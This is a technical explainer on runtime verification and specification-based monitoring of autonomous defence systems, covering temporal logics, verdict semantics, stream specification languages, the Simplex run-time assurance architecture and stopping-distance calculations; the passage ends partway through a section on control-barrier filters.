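# Runtime verification and specification-based monitoring of autonomous systems in defence

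## What a runtime monitor is and who in defence relies on it

A runtime monitor is a small program or electronic circuit that observes a running system and checks its behaviour against a precise written rule. Researchers and engineers have used them on aircraft, cars, railways, robots and medical equipment. They are particularly useful to armed forces for monitoring autonomous systems, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines as systems that make their own decisions and act on them without external supervision or control. Because nobody is at the controls, a mistake may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

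Runtime verification is the discipline behind these devices. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. It is also called, among other names, runtime monitoring, trace analysis and dynamic analysis, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Runtime Verification*.

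### One aircraft and two rules

An uncrewed aircraft might be allowed to fly only inside a boundary drawn on a map, and to release a store (anything an aircraft carries and drops, from a supply canister to a bomb) only while a human authorisation is current.

The monitor on this aircraft reads a *trace*, a time-ordered record of events or measurements: position, the state of the authorisation, and any release command. Each restriction becomes a *specification*, a rule about traces written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, usually some form of temporal logic. The *monitor* is the software or hardware that checks the trace against the specification and outputs a *verdict*. In an invented trace, the aircraft flies straight at the boundary at 30 metres per second, and the authorisation lapses after ten seconds.

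| Time | Position | Authorisation | Release command | Boundary rule | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 400 m inside | none | no | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 4 s | 280 m inside | current | no | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 8 s | 160 m inside | current | yes | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 12 s | 40 m inside | lapsed | yes | not yet decided | violated |
| 16 s | 80 m outside | lapsed | no | violated | violated |

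Neither rule has been broken in the first eight seconds, but neither has the verdict "satisfied". Leucker and Schallhart hold that such a verdict would mislead, because the next observation may already break the rule. Some rules never receive a final verdict. If every request for authorisation must "eventually" receive an answer, with no deadline, a late answer may always still arrive and a further request may always go unanswered. This rule lacks *monitorability*, the possibility that a finite trace can show whether the rule is satisfied or violated. A monitor can also output a number, such as the smallest distance to the boundary so far, which is 40 metres at the fourth entry and minus 80 at the last. This margin is the *robustness* of the trace.

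The word "current" needs a more precise definition than the table gives. Someone has to decide how long an authorisation lasts, whether a revocation takes effect when the commander sends it or when the aircraft receives it, and whether permission for one store covers the next. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns that a specification, like program code, can differ from what its writer intended. He recommends running it first on recorded or simulated traces in which engineers have marked when an alarm should come.

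A monitor's verdict is based on the trace, so it can be wrong about the world if the sensor data is wrong. If the satellite receiver places the aircraft 200 metres from its true position, even a flawless monitor can reach the wrong conclusion about whether the aircraft has crossed the boundary. Monitors therefore often include rules that check the sensors. Schwenger describes rules ranging from simple bounds (altitude may not be negative), through comparisons between sensors (satellite position against an inertial unit's estimate), to mission-level rules (reaching a waypoint in time). The mission-level rules largely assume that the sensor values are correct, so they depend on the lower-level checks.

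Schirmer (2025) explains in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that a monitor on the aircraft's own computer has direct access to internal data and a shared clock, whereas one on separate hardware has access to less data and takes more effort to synchronise. However, the separate monitor keeps running if the flight computer crashes.

### Checking logs, raising alarms and taking control

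Engineers can check the same specification against a finished log or during a live flight. With a log, the program has the whole trace, can go over it repeatedly in either direction, and doesn't have to produce a result in time for a decision. A live monitor must process events in order and as fast as they arrive, on a computer with limited memory and power. Schwenger points out that live monitoring also helps investigators after a mission, because the monitor has already filtered and condensed the data relevant to safety, while ordinary system logs may omit much of the sensor data for lack of storage.

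To enforce the release rule, a monitor must run live between the command and the release mechanism, where it can stop the aircraft from dropping a store without authority. A log-based check can only detect the violation afterwards.

Stopping the drop goes beyond runtime verification as Leucker and Schallhart define it. They limit the term to detecting violations and treat any reaction as a further layer built on top. When a monitor can override an untrusted controller or replace it with a trusted one, the arrangement is called *run-time assurance* (RTA). The trusted behaviour is called the *recovery function*. For the boundary rule, it might be a turn for home. Schirmer connects this design to the aviation standard ASTM F3269-21, in which safety monitors identify unsafe behaviour and switch to recovery functions when necessary.

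A monitor that intervenes has to act before the rule is broken. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the example aircraft turns with a radius of about 160 metres, ignoring wind and the time it takes to roll into the turn. At eight seconds, it can just avoid the boundary by turning. At twelve seconds, it is still inside the boundary, so the rule still holds, but the same turn can no longer keep it there. The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which the recovery function can still keep the system safe, and the aircraft left it about five seconds before crossing the boundary. One practical response is to predict breaches. For example, Schirmer extended a boundary specification for drones so that the monitor computes the time remaining until a possible breach.

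A monitor that acts early can act unnecessarily. If engineers set the turn-back distance at 300 metres to allow for gusts, the monitor will turn back an aircraft that is patrolling legitimately near the edge. Such a *nuisance activation* may cause the mission to fail, and it may lead operators to switch the monitor off.

### Origins

Monitors that intervene go back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, work done for the US Department of Defense at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to upgrade feedback control and radar systems without shutting them down. The usual safeguard was to run identical software on several computers and use the majority's output, but then upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect, and a faulty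 upgrade to the majority brought the system down. Simplex instead let new software control the equipment under the supervision of a trusted safety unit. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a far simpler system than an aircraft, audience members inserted arbitrary bugs into the control program, and by its builders' account control never got worse. The Software Engineering Institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016) lists two further prototypes, a diving control system funded by the Navy and an F-16 manoeuvring study funded by the Air Force and run on a Lockheed Martin simulator. It also names the F-22 and F-35 as notable applications of Simplex principles, but this is the institute's account of its own influence, and it does not identify which functions on those aircraft use them.

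Monitoring against formal specifications developed separately, among researchers who worked on proving software correct. In 1998 Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues observed in *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance* that even when a design has been verified, the running program still has to be checked. A year later Kim, Viswanathan and Ben-Abdallah, in *Formally Specified Monitoring of Temporal Properties*, presented the framework, MaC, as a bridge between formal specification, which analyses designs, and testing, which examines real programs but lacks formal rigour. This approach later became known as runtime verification, according to *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* by Kannan, Kim and colleagues. Temporal Rover, a commercial tool by Doron Drusinsky, dates from the same early period. By 2003 Drusinsky was at the US Naval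 Postgraduate School, where Drusinsky and Shing (2003), in *Monitoring Temporal Logic Specifications Combined with Time Series Constraints*, extended monitoring from true-or-false events to changing measurements, so that a rule could require a value to remain stable or limit its average.

### Between testing and proof

Testing examines some of a system's executions before it is used. For example, a team flies the aircraft toward the boundary fifty times in different winds and records what happens. This takes comparatively little effort and tests the real machine, but it does not guarantee what will happen on the fifty-first approach. Proof, or formal verification, covers every execution of a mathematical model. Engineers show that every trace σ of a model M satisfies a property φ, usually written σ ⊨ φ. The guarantee is strong, but it takes a lot of effort to obtain and holds only for the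 model. Schirmer adds that proof scales badly to machines whose physical motion is continuous.

A runtime monitor checks whether the single trace σ that the machine is producing satisfies the property φ used in formal proof, written σ ⊨ φ. This is much easier than proving that every possible trace satisfies φ. Leucker and Schallhart compare the monitor's task to testing whether one word belongs to a language, and the proof to testing whether one entire language lies inside another. A monitor also needs no model of the system, so it works on purchased software whose source code the buyer has never seen. Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor that stays in the finished product as "testing forever".

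The phrase slightly overstates what the method can do. A test failure on the range leads to a repair, whereas a violation in service may already be the accident, and a monitor gives no information about flights that have not taken place. Monitoring also does not remove the need for proof. Tools generate the monitor from its specification, and Schirmer counts the formal proof of that translation as a main strength of the approach, but any error in the specification carries over into the monitor. When he applied a verification tool to existing avionics specifications, he found previously unknown critical bugs.

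Learned components strengthen the case for checks during operation. Traditional flight control follows algorithms that engineers have written out, and their stability can be proved using control theory. A neural network that picks out vehicles in camera images comes with few such guarantees, if any. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), one of whom is a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, expect fielded learning systems to meet states they have never experienced and still have to act. They argue that a high score on a test set can lead to overconfidence because relying on it means assuming that future data will resemble past data, which is a poor assumption for government systems in contested environments. They point to Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which combines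 proof at design time with monitoring in operation.

The environment poses a similar problem even for systems without learned components. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between the environment as designers modelled it and the one the machine meets the "reality gap". He lists runtime checks among several remedies, along with limiting the number of hard-to-analyse components. He also cites a result that suggests work before deployment is still useful. A crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test, although the researchers already knew what to look for, unlike a team preparing for a first deployment.

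A monitor is more useful for a learned component when it can check the rule without relying on that component. It can check the boundary rule using a position and a map, without any knowledge of the network that chose the route. A rule that the aircraft may release a weapon only over an enemy vehicle is much harder to check, because the network's own judgement may be the only evidence that the vehicle is hostile. A second sensor helps only partly. Schirmer's specification for safe landing compares a learned object detector with a conventional one that uses laser ranging, which can confirm that an object is there but not whose it is.

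### The assurance case and the decisions that rest on it

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the example aircraft, the top claim might be that it will not leave the boundary during daylight flights over a particular range. Without a monitor, the developer has to argue that the route-planning software never makes a serious mistake. With run-time assurance, the developer can tolerate planning mistakes but has to show that the specification captures the intended boundary, the position data are accurate enough, the monitor reaches its verdict in time, and the recovery function works from every state in which the monitor may trigger it. Proof can support the claim about the monitor's logic, but the claim about position data needs measurements, and the claim about recovery needs flight trials as well as analysis. Ellis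 and colleagues treat the output of assurance techniques as supporting evidence for a safety assurance case, and they want it to help acquisition staff communicate risk to leaders objectively.

A regulator or certifier must decide whether to permit the system and under which conditions. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. This is a legal rather than a scientific assessment, and it relies on standards for guidance on how to prove compliance. They found in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for automatic checking, and that most standards had little or nothing on autonomy. A certifier may also need to know why a system acted. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit, either because it has the wrong limit stored or because speeding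 is the only way to avoid a crash. Similarly, an aircraft that leaves its boundary to avoid another aircraft produces much the same position trace as one with a faulty map, so the certifier can tell them apart only if the trace also includes some of the software's reasons.

The commander has the narrower decision of whether to use the system on this mission, and has to make it by a deadline. A certificate for the type settles only part of that decision. Someone still has to confirm that the right boundary has been loaded for the mission and that the expected weather and jamming fall within the conditions the assurance case assumed. The plan also has to account for the recovery function. Turning for home is safe on a training range, but in an operation it may leave troops without the support they were counting on, or take the aircraft back over an air defence battery.

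A user, who may be the operator at the ground station or a soldier underneath the aircraft with no screen, has to decide whether to rely on the system now. An alarm helps only if it leaves time to act. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the flight is safe, that the monitor has stopped working, or that there is a danger nobody wrote a rule for.

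## Specification languages and the verdicts a monitor can give

The two rules for the example aircraft are still in English, and an engineer has to rewrite them in a specification language before a tool can generate a monitor from them. Most of these languages build on linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977.

### Four operators

LTL formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each entry of a trace. For the aircraft, these might be *inside* (the position is within the boundary), *release* (the entry contains a release command) and *current* (an authorisation is in force). Connectives such as "and", "not" and "if ... then" combine propositions within one entry, while temporal operators connect different entries.

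| Operator | Symbol | True at an entry when |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p holds at this entry and at every later one |
| eventually p | F p | p holds at this entry or at some later one |
| p until q | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every entry before that |
| previously p | Y p | p held at the entry just before this one |

The operator "p since q" (p S q), which is related to "previously", is true when q held at some entry up to now and p has held at every entry after it.

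The boundary rule becomes G *inside*, and the release rule becomes G(*release* → *current*), where the arrow means "if ... then". The second formula assumes that the trace records whether an authorisation is current. If the trace contains only the messages that grant or revoke an authorisation, the engineer has to build the definition into the rule as G(*release* → (¬*revoke* S *grant*)), where S means "since". Every release command must then follow a grant with no revocation after it. A time limit on "since" would make the authorisation expire. Because the condition refers only to past entries, a monitor can judge each release command as it arrives, which is essential if it has to block the release.

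A third rule for the same aircraft needs "until". The aircraft may release nothing until it has passed its arming check: ¬*release* U *armed*.

### Three verdicts, then four

LTL defines truth on infinite traces, whereas a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), close this gap by considering every way in which the trace might go on. For a trace u and a rule φ, the verdict is

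- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- violated, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- not yet decided, in all other cases.

A finite trace that settles the rule as satisfied is a *good prefix*, and one that settles it as violated is a *bad prefix*. For the arming rule, a trace with a release command before the check is a bad prefix. A trace with the check before any release command is a good prefix, and the monitor can then stop. The boundary rule can be settled only as violated.

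The definition also requires the monitor to give its verdict at the earliest possible entry. Suppose a single specification requires the aircraft to eventually drop its supplies and never to drop anything after an abort. If an abort comes before the drop, no continuation can meet both requirements, so the verdict is "violated" at the abort. Two separate monitors, one for each requirement, would both still output "not yet decided".

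"Not yet decided" covers different situations, so in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart divide it into "possibly true" and "possibly false". Their monitor evaluates an undecided rule a second time as though the trace had just ended. An unfulfilled "eventually" then counts as false, and an unbroken "always" counts as true. For the rule that every request for authorisation is eventually answered, the verdict is "possibly false" while a request is open and "possibly true" otherwise. Drusinsky's Temporal Rover seems to have already worked this way. "Possibly" does not express a probability, and a request that has waited an hour produces the same verdict as one that has waited a second.

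After landing, the trace has no possible continuations, so Schirmer defines his logics on complete finite traces, where "always inside" is true if the log shows that the aircraft never left the boundary. The same rule can therefore be undecided throughout a flight and satisfied in the analysis afterwards. Anyone comparing the two records needs to know which definition each tool used.

### How a monitor processes events

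Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, set out the standard construction of a monitor from an LTL formula:

1. The tool converts the formula into an automaton, a graph of states and transitions, that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it.
2. It marks every state from which at least one satisfying infinite trace can still start.
3. It treats the marked states as the accepting states of an automaton for finite traces, and rebuilds this automaton so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
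4. It repeats these steps for the negation of the formula.
5. It runs the two automata side by side. If the automaton for the formula rejects the trace, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation rejects it, the verdict is "satisfied". If both accept, the rule is undecided.

The monitor for the arming rule has three states. It starts in a waiting state with the verdict "not yet decided" and stays there while entries contain neither a release command nor a passed check. A passed check moves it to a permanent "satisfied" state, and a release command without a passed check moves it to a permanent "violated" state. If the trace consists of two empty entries, a release command and then a passed check, the verdict becomes "violated" at the third entry and the later check does not change it.

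Such a monitor stores only its current state and processes each event with one lookup. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely happens in practice. When Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for a collection of real-world specifications, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

### Deadlines

LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them. Timed logics add time intervals to the operators. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, gives an example from work on NASA's Swift uncrewed aircraft. The example uses mission-time LTL, a variant for missions of finite length, to require that the aircraft reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command: G(*takeoff* → F[0,40] *altitude ≥ 600*).

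The rule "every abort is followed by weapon-safe within 2 s" has the same form: G(*abort* → F[0,2] *safe*). Its monitor has to store a deadline as well as a state.

| Time | Event | Stored deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | abort | 12.0 s | not yet decided |
| 11.0 s | none | 12.0 s | not yet decided |
| 11.4 s | weapon-safe | none | not yet decided |
| 20.0 s | abort | 22.0 s | not yet decided |
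| 21.0 s | none | 22.0 s | not yet decided |
| 22.1 s | none | 22.0 s, missed | violated |

One second after each abort, the rule is undecided because the weapon-safe message may still arrive. The message at 11.4 seconds meets the first deadline but does not satisfy the rule permanently, since further aborts may follow. After the second abort, two seconds pass without a message, which violates the rule regardless of what happens later.

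The violation at 22.1 seconds results only from the passage of time. The monitor needs its own clock, because a monitor that runs only when a message arrives would miss this violation if the weapon controller had failed and stopped sending.

The rule can also delay the verdict by up to two seconds, in which time the example aircraft can fly 60 metres. An engineer can rewrite the rule to refer only to the past ("no abort has been waiting for more than 2 s"), but the verdict comes at the same moment, because both outcomes remain possible until the deadline. An earlier warning needs a stricter rule, such as one that raises an alert after one second.

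How much memory a monitor needs depends on how answers match requests. In the abort rule, one weapon-safe message answers every open abort, so the monitor only has to store the oldest deadline. If each answer belongs to a particular numbered request, the monitor has to store the deadline of every open request. Schwenger illustrates the risk with the rule "every request must be granted within one second". The number of requests that will arrive within the second is unknown in advance, so a monitor that stores each arrival time may need more memory than the aircraft has.

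### Margins instead of yes or no

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies timed operators to measurements. Each proposition has a function f that turns the current measurements into a number, and the proposition holds when that number is at least zero. For "altitude stays at or above 150 m", the function is the altitude minus 150. The robustness of a longer formula follows from its parts, by rules that Schirmer sets out:

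- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller value, "or" the larger;
- "always" takes the minimum over the interval;
- "eventually" takes the maximum over the interval.

For the rule "always at or above 150 m", altitude samples of 210, 180 and 165 metres give values of 60, 30 and 15. "Always" takes the minimum, so the margin is 15 metres. A fourth sample of 140 metres would lower it to minus 10, a violation. For the rule "eventually at or above 200 m", the same three samples give 10, minus 20 and minus 35. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so the margin is 10 metres.

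Operators can also be nested, as in Schirmer's rule for a drone landing on a ship. At some point, the drone must hold a position 20 metres behind the ship for several time steps. The function is two metres minus the drone's distance from that position, so its value is 1.5 when the drone is half a metre away. To compute the robustness, a program takes the minimum of each run of six consecutive values and then the maximum of those minimums.

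During a flight, the 15-metre margin is provisional because later samples can reduce it but not raise it. Schirmer cites a method by Deshmukh and colleagues that instead outputs an interval, bounded by the worst and best values that any continuation of the flight could still produce. After three samples, the interval for the altitude rule runs from minus infinity to 15 metres.

Robustness is useful in development because it shows how close a run came to failure. According to Schirmer and colleagues, Toyota has investigated using it to steer simulations, changing the inputs from run to run so that the margin shrinks until a rule breaks. When a rule combines measurements in different units, engineers have to scale them first. Otherwise, if the altitude margin is 15 metres and the speed margin is 2 metres per second, "and" returns 2 because it is the smaller number, even though 2 metres per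 second may not be the tighter margin.

### Stream languages

A stream language describes a monitor as a set of equations. Input streams carry the sensor values and messages, output streams compute new values from them, and triggers raise alarms. In Lola, which researchers first presented for monitoring digital circuits, the release rule looks roughly like this:

```
input bool grant, revoke, release
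output bool current := if revoke { false }
                       else { grant | current[-1, false] }
trigger release & !current with "Release without authority"
```

The expression `current[-1, false]` is another way to write "previously". It fetches the stream's previous value, or "false" at the start of the trace. The writer has to choose this default, and "false" means that the aircraft begins without authority. The Lola equations also differ from the earlier formula when a grant and a revocation arrive in the same entry, because the formula then allows a release and the equations forbid it. Neither is a logical error, so somebody has to decide which one the commander intended.

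Copilot is a similar language whose specifications, according to Schirmer, compile into C code that runs in constant time and memory. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, by Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, mentions Copilot's use for checking whether airspeed sensors agree.

Lola specifications can also refer to future values, in which case the monitor stores the unfinished calculation until those values arrive. At 50 entries per second, looking two seconds ahead means a delay of 100 entries. Lola's developers define an efficient part of the language that excludes unlimited lookahead and runs in constant memory. According to Schwenger, RTLola, the real-time version, permits no access to future values.

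In exchange, RTLola can calculate a monitor's memory needs before the flight. For each stream, the monitor stores past values only as far back as the rules refer to them. For an average over a time window, it stores one intermediate result per evaluation, however many readings arrive. A ten-second average updated five times a second needs 50 intermediate results, or 400 bytes at eight bytes each. This works for sums and averages, which the monitor can compute from partial results, but not for a median, which requires all the readings. Memory needs also can't be calculated in advance for rules that start a new timer for each waypoint or approaching aircraft, unless the writer limits how many timers can run at once.

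Counting at fixed intervals also loses some precision. In Schwenger's example, a barometer must deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second, and a monitor counts them once per second. If three readings arrive in the first half of one second and seven in the second half, and the next second reverses the pattern, both counts are ten. The monitor misses the violation between the midpoints of those two seconds, when 14 readings arrived within one second.

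Schirmer compares an RTLola specification with handwritten code for the rule that, after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second. The specification takes three lines, while the handwritten code takes about forty and needs a separate timer running in parallel, which is a common source of errors. This is a single example from an advocate of the approach, but he also lists its drawbacks. No language covers every type of rule, most tools are academic, engineers rarely learn such languages in their training, and replacing monitoring code that an authority has approved costs money.

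### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The rule that every request is eventually answered, G(*request* → F *answer*), is not monitorable. No finite trace is a good or bad prefix for it, so the three-valued verdict is always "not yet decided". Every finite trace is therefore an *ugly prefix*, meaning a trace after which no finite continuation can settle the rule.

Adding a deadline, as in G(*request* → F[0,5] *answer*), lets the monitor detect every violation, because any request that stays open for more than five seconds breaks the rule. The monitor still cannot declare the rule satisfied during operation. Such a rule is called a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many events. In a *co-safety property*, such as "eventually the aircraft lands", every satisfaction shows up after finitely many events.

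Under the usual definition, from Pnueli and Zaks, a rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Bauer and colleagues show that this class is larger than safety and co-safety properties together. However, a system can violate a monitorable rule without the monitor ever reporting it. The rule "always stay inside the boundary and eventually deliver the supplies" is monitorable because the aircraft could leave the boundary at any time, and the monitor would then report a violation. But if the aircraft circles inside the boundary forever without delivering anything, the monitor will never report a violation. A buyer who asks only whether a rule is monitorable may not learn that the monitor can't check part of it.

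Ferrando and Cardoso argue that rules with ugly prefixes can still be useful if the monitor detects when it has reached one. Their partial monitor has a fourth verdict, "give up". The tool takes a finished monitor and checks, for each undecided state, whether any path leads to "satisfied" or "violated". If none does, it relabels the state "give up".

Their example is a simulated rover inspecting a nuclear facility. Radiation must stay low until it becomes either high or medium. After a high reading the rover must eventually go to decontamination, and after a medium reading it must inspect the tanks repeatedly, forever. On the high branch the monitor can confirm the move to decontamination. On the medium branch it gives up immediately, which frees computing resources and informs the operator that the absence of an alarm is no longer evidence of compliance. However, even on the high branch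 this monitor can never report that the rover failed to go, because "eventually" has no deadline. If that failure is the danger, adding a time limit is more useful than adding the fourth verdict.

Ferrando and Cardoso point out that a rule may also become monitorable under assumptions about how the system behaves. For example, if we assume that the ground station answers within five seconds or not at all, a monitor can report a failure when a request is still open after five seconds, but that verdict may be wrong if the assumption is false.

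### Missing and noisy observations

All these definitions assume that the trace is complete and correct. If the weapon-safe message never reaches the monitor, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. If the abort message is missing, no deadline starts, and the monitor reports no violation whatever the weapon does.

Old data cause a related problem. Sensors and radio links deliver values at different times, so a rule that combines two inputs may have a fresh value for only one of them. Schwenger explains that RTLola rejects such a rule until the writer chooses whether to evaluate it only when both values arrive together or to use the latest value of each. Using the latest value is risky for an authorisation, because if the radio link fails just after a grant, a revocation can't get through and the monitor still treats the grant as current. An expiry time in the rule limits how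 long the monitor can rely on the old value.

When the size of the measurement error is known, robustness offers a simple check. If the altimeter is accurate to within 10 metres, a margin of 15 metres means the true altitude was at least 155 metres at each sample, although it may have dropped lower between samples. Another common remedy is to raise an alarm only when a problem persists. One of Schwenger's specifications requires two speed readings to disagree three times in a row before it raises an alarm. This reduces nuisance alarms, but at one reading per second it also delays a justified alarm by two seconds.

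Sometimes the monitor cannot observe the property it has to check. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023), by radar researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, discusses an example. A radar's operators want to limit its rate of false detections, but the radar has no independent knowledge of where the targets are. The researchers instead use each detection's distance from the predicted path, because real targets move fairly smoothly and a detection far from that path is probably false. Their rule requires at least 95 per cent confidence that the false detection rate is no higher than 1.8 per cent.

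In a simulation, 8 of 1,000 detections were false, so the true rate of 0.8 per cent was well within the limit. The monitor needed about 800 detections to reach the required confidence, and until then it would have reported to the operator that the requirement was not met. Three-valued verdicts avoid this confusion of insufficient evidence with failure. The researchers tuned the monitor by comparing the track with and without the false detections, which is impossible with a real target. They describe the example as illustrative and say that real applications need a method that uses fewer samples. Where neither direct nor indirect evidence is available, they recommend redesigning the radar to supply more data to the monitor.

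### What engineers wrote for uncrewed aircraft

Adolf and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Saarland University, spent about a year adding Lola monitors to ARTIS, DLR's family of uncrewed research aircraft. They interviewed the engineers responsible for each component, wrote the specifications with them and checked the results against recordings of known test runs. They had to add decimal arithmetic and trigonometry to Lola so that it could compute distances on a map.

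One of the three groups of published rules covers sensor data. These rules check how often values arrive and whether the satellite position jumps. The jump rule compares the distance between two successive positions with the distance expected from the measured speed, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than one metre. At 30 metres per second and 50 updates per second, the aircraft covers 0.6 metres between updates, so a change of more than 1.6 metres counts as a jump. A false position whose error grows by less than a metre per update would not trigger the alarm, even though the error could reach nearly 50 metres in a second. The rule is therefore better at detecting sudden faults than at detecting an adversary who shifts the signal gradually.

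Rules for flight phases detect when the speed hardly changes for more than three seconds, compare actual with commanded speed, and warn of low fuel and battery charge. Rules for the mission software track its 17 states, such as landing, detect invalid transitions between them, and limit a landing to 20 seconds.

Two of these rules are wrong as printed. The fuel rule computes the fraction of fuel that the aircraft has used, but warns when this fraction is below 50, 25 and 10 per cent, so all three warnings would appear at take-off with a full tank. The landing rule is meant to report an error if the aircraft is still in its landing state after 20 seconds, but the line before it keeps the timer at zero throughout that state, so it can never report the error. These mistakes may be in the publication and not in the monitors that ran, but they show how easily a short formal rule can go wrong.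 Recordings of normal landings would not expose the landing mistake, because a correct rule would also report no error on them, so a test would need a trace in which the landing takes too long.

Researchers at DLR and partners in Saarbrücken and Iowa later arranged such rules in five levels, from single components to the conditions for the whole operation. Schirmer gives examples of timed and ordered rules for each level.

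| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner delivers at least one valid measurement every second |
| System | Acceleration, summed over one second, matches the change in speed |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
| Operation | When an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds |

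The order of waypoints can be written with only the basic operators: (¬B U A) and (¬G U B) and F G. The helicopter rule is also short, but it depends on a sensor or data link that reliably detects the helicopter.

The ARTIS monitors needed little computing time. Adolf and colleagues report that their program checked logs covering up to 15 minutes of simulated flight within seconds. On a test rig with the real flight computer, the control software kept its normal rate of 50 cycles per second, with slight deviations when the monitor processed data in bursts of 100 entries.

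Adolf and colleagues call developing such specifications "extremely difficult and expensive", but they describe the benefits for debugging, testing and documentation as "immense". They give no figures for hours, money or errors found, and they don't compare their work with that of a team using ordinary methods. Some of them helped to develop Lola, so their admission about the difficulty and expense is more credible than their claim about the benefits.

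## Proofs about monitors and the interventions they trigger

When a monitor can take control, its designers have to prove both that the trigger point starts the recovery function early enough, given how the machine moves, and that the monitor's program calculates that point correctly. Researchers prove these separately, with different mathematics, so an assurance case also has to show that the two proofs fit together.

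### The Simplex switch and the recoverable set

In the Simplex architecture, a switch forwards the untrusted controller's commands until a monitor finds that they would lead to danger, and then forwards the recovery function's commands. A proof that this works depends on the recoverable set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial whose lead author works for the US Air Force, distinguishes this set from the larger set of states that currently break no rule.

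The recoverable set S has to be *forward invariant* under the recovery function, which means that a machine that starts in S and follows the recovery function stays in S forever. The proof is then short:

1. The machine starts in S.
2. At each time step, the monitor calculates the state that the untrusted command would lead to.
3. If that state is in S, the switch forwards the command, so the machine stays in S.
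4. If it is not, the recovery function acts, and because S is forward invariant, the machine stays in S.

This argument holds for any untrusted controller, including a neural network or a person, so it remains valid when engineers replace that controller's software. It requires that the monitor has accurate state information, that the model predicts the next state correctly, and that someone has found S.

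Finding S is hard. Engineers can derive a formula for it before the mission, but the methods work poorly for machines with many state variables. The resulting set is also often much smaller than necessary, which causes nuisance activations. The alternative is to test individual states during operation by simulating the recovery function from each one. A state is recoverable if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, this may mean standing still in a safe place, and for a fixed-wing aircraft, circling in clear airspace.

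A simulation computes the path only at certain moments. At 20 metres per second, with one point every half second, the points are 10 metres apart and a narrow obstacle can fit between them. Hobbs and colleagues concede that checking only these points does not strictly prove safety, but they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes. They suggest smaller time steps or extra margin as remedies. Because paths are checked during operation, the planner that proposes them can be unverified. The vehicle stores the last path that passed the check and follows it if the planner fails to find another.

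### A vehicle that brakes too late

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The brakes take effect half a second after the measurement that triggers the recovery. The vehicle travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during that delay and another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop. If an engineer forgets the delay and sets the trigger at 50 metres, the vehicle has only 40 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

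For a speed v, a delay δ and a braking rate a, the vehicle is in the recoverable set if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ vδ + v² / (2a).

The required distance grows quickly with speed. At 10 metres per second it is only 17.5 metres, so a fixed trigger at 60 metres would stop a slow vehicle much earlier than necessary. A monitor that applies the formula to the current speed avoids this.

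The 60-metre trigger has no margin, so even small departures from the design cause an overrun.

| Departure from the design | True distance at trigger | Distance needed | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 m | 60 m | none |
| Range sensor reads 5 m too far | 55 m | 60 m | 5 m |
| Untrusted controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 60 m | 65.4 m | 5.4 m |
| Delay is 1 s | 60 m | 70 m | 10 m |
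| Brakes reach only 3 m/s² | 60 m | 76.7 m | 16.7 m |

Acceleration before the brakes take effect is easy to overlook. The untrusted controller is still driving during that time, so the calculation has to assume the worst command the controller could give.

### Filters that correct the command

A Simplex switch acts abruptly, and near the edge of the recoverable set it may alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators. One remedy is to latch the switch so that the recovery function keeps control until a separate release condition holds. Another is a *control-barrier filter*, which changes the untrusted command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering.

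The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

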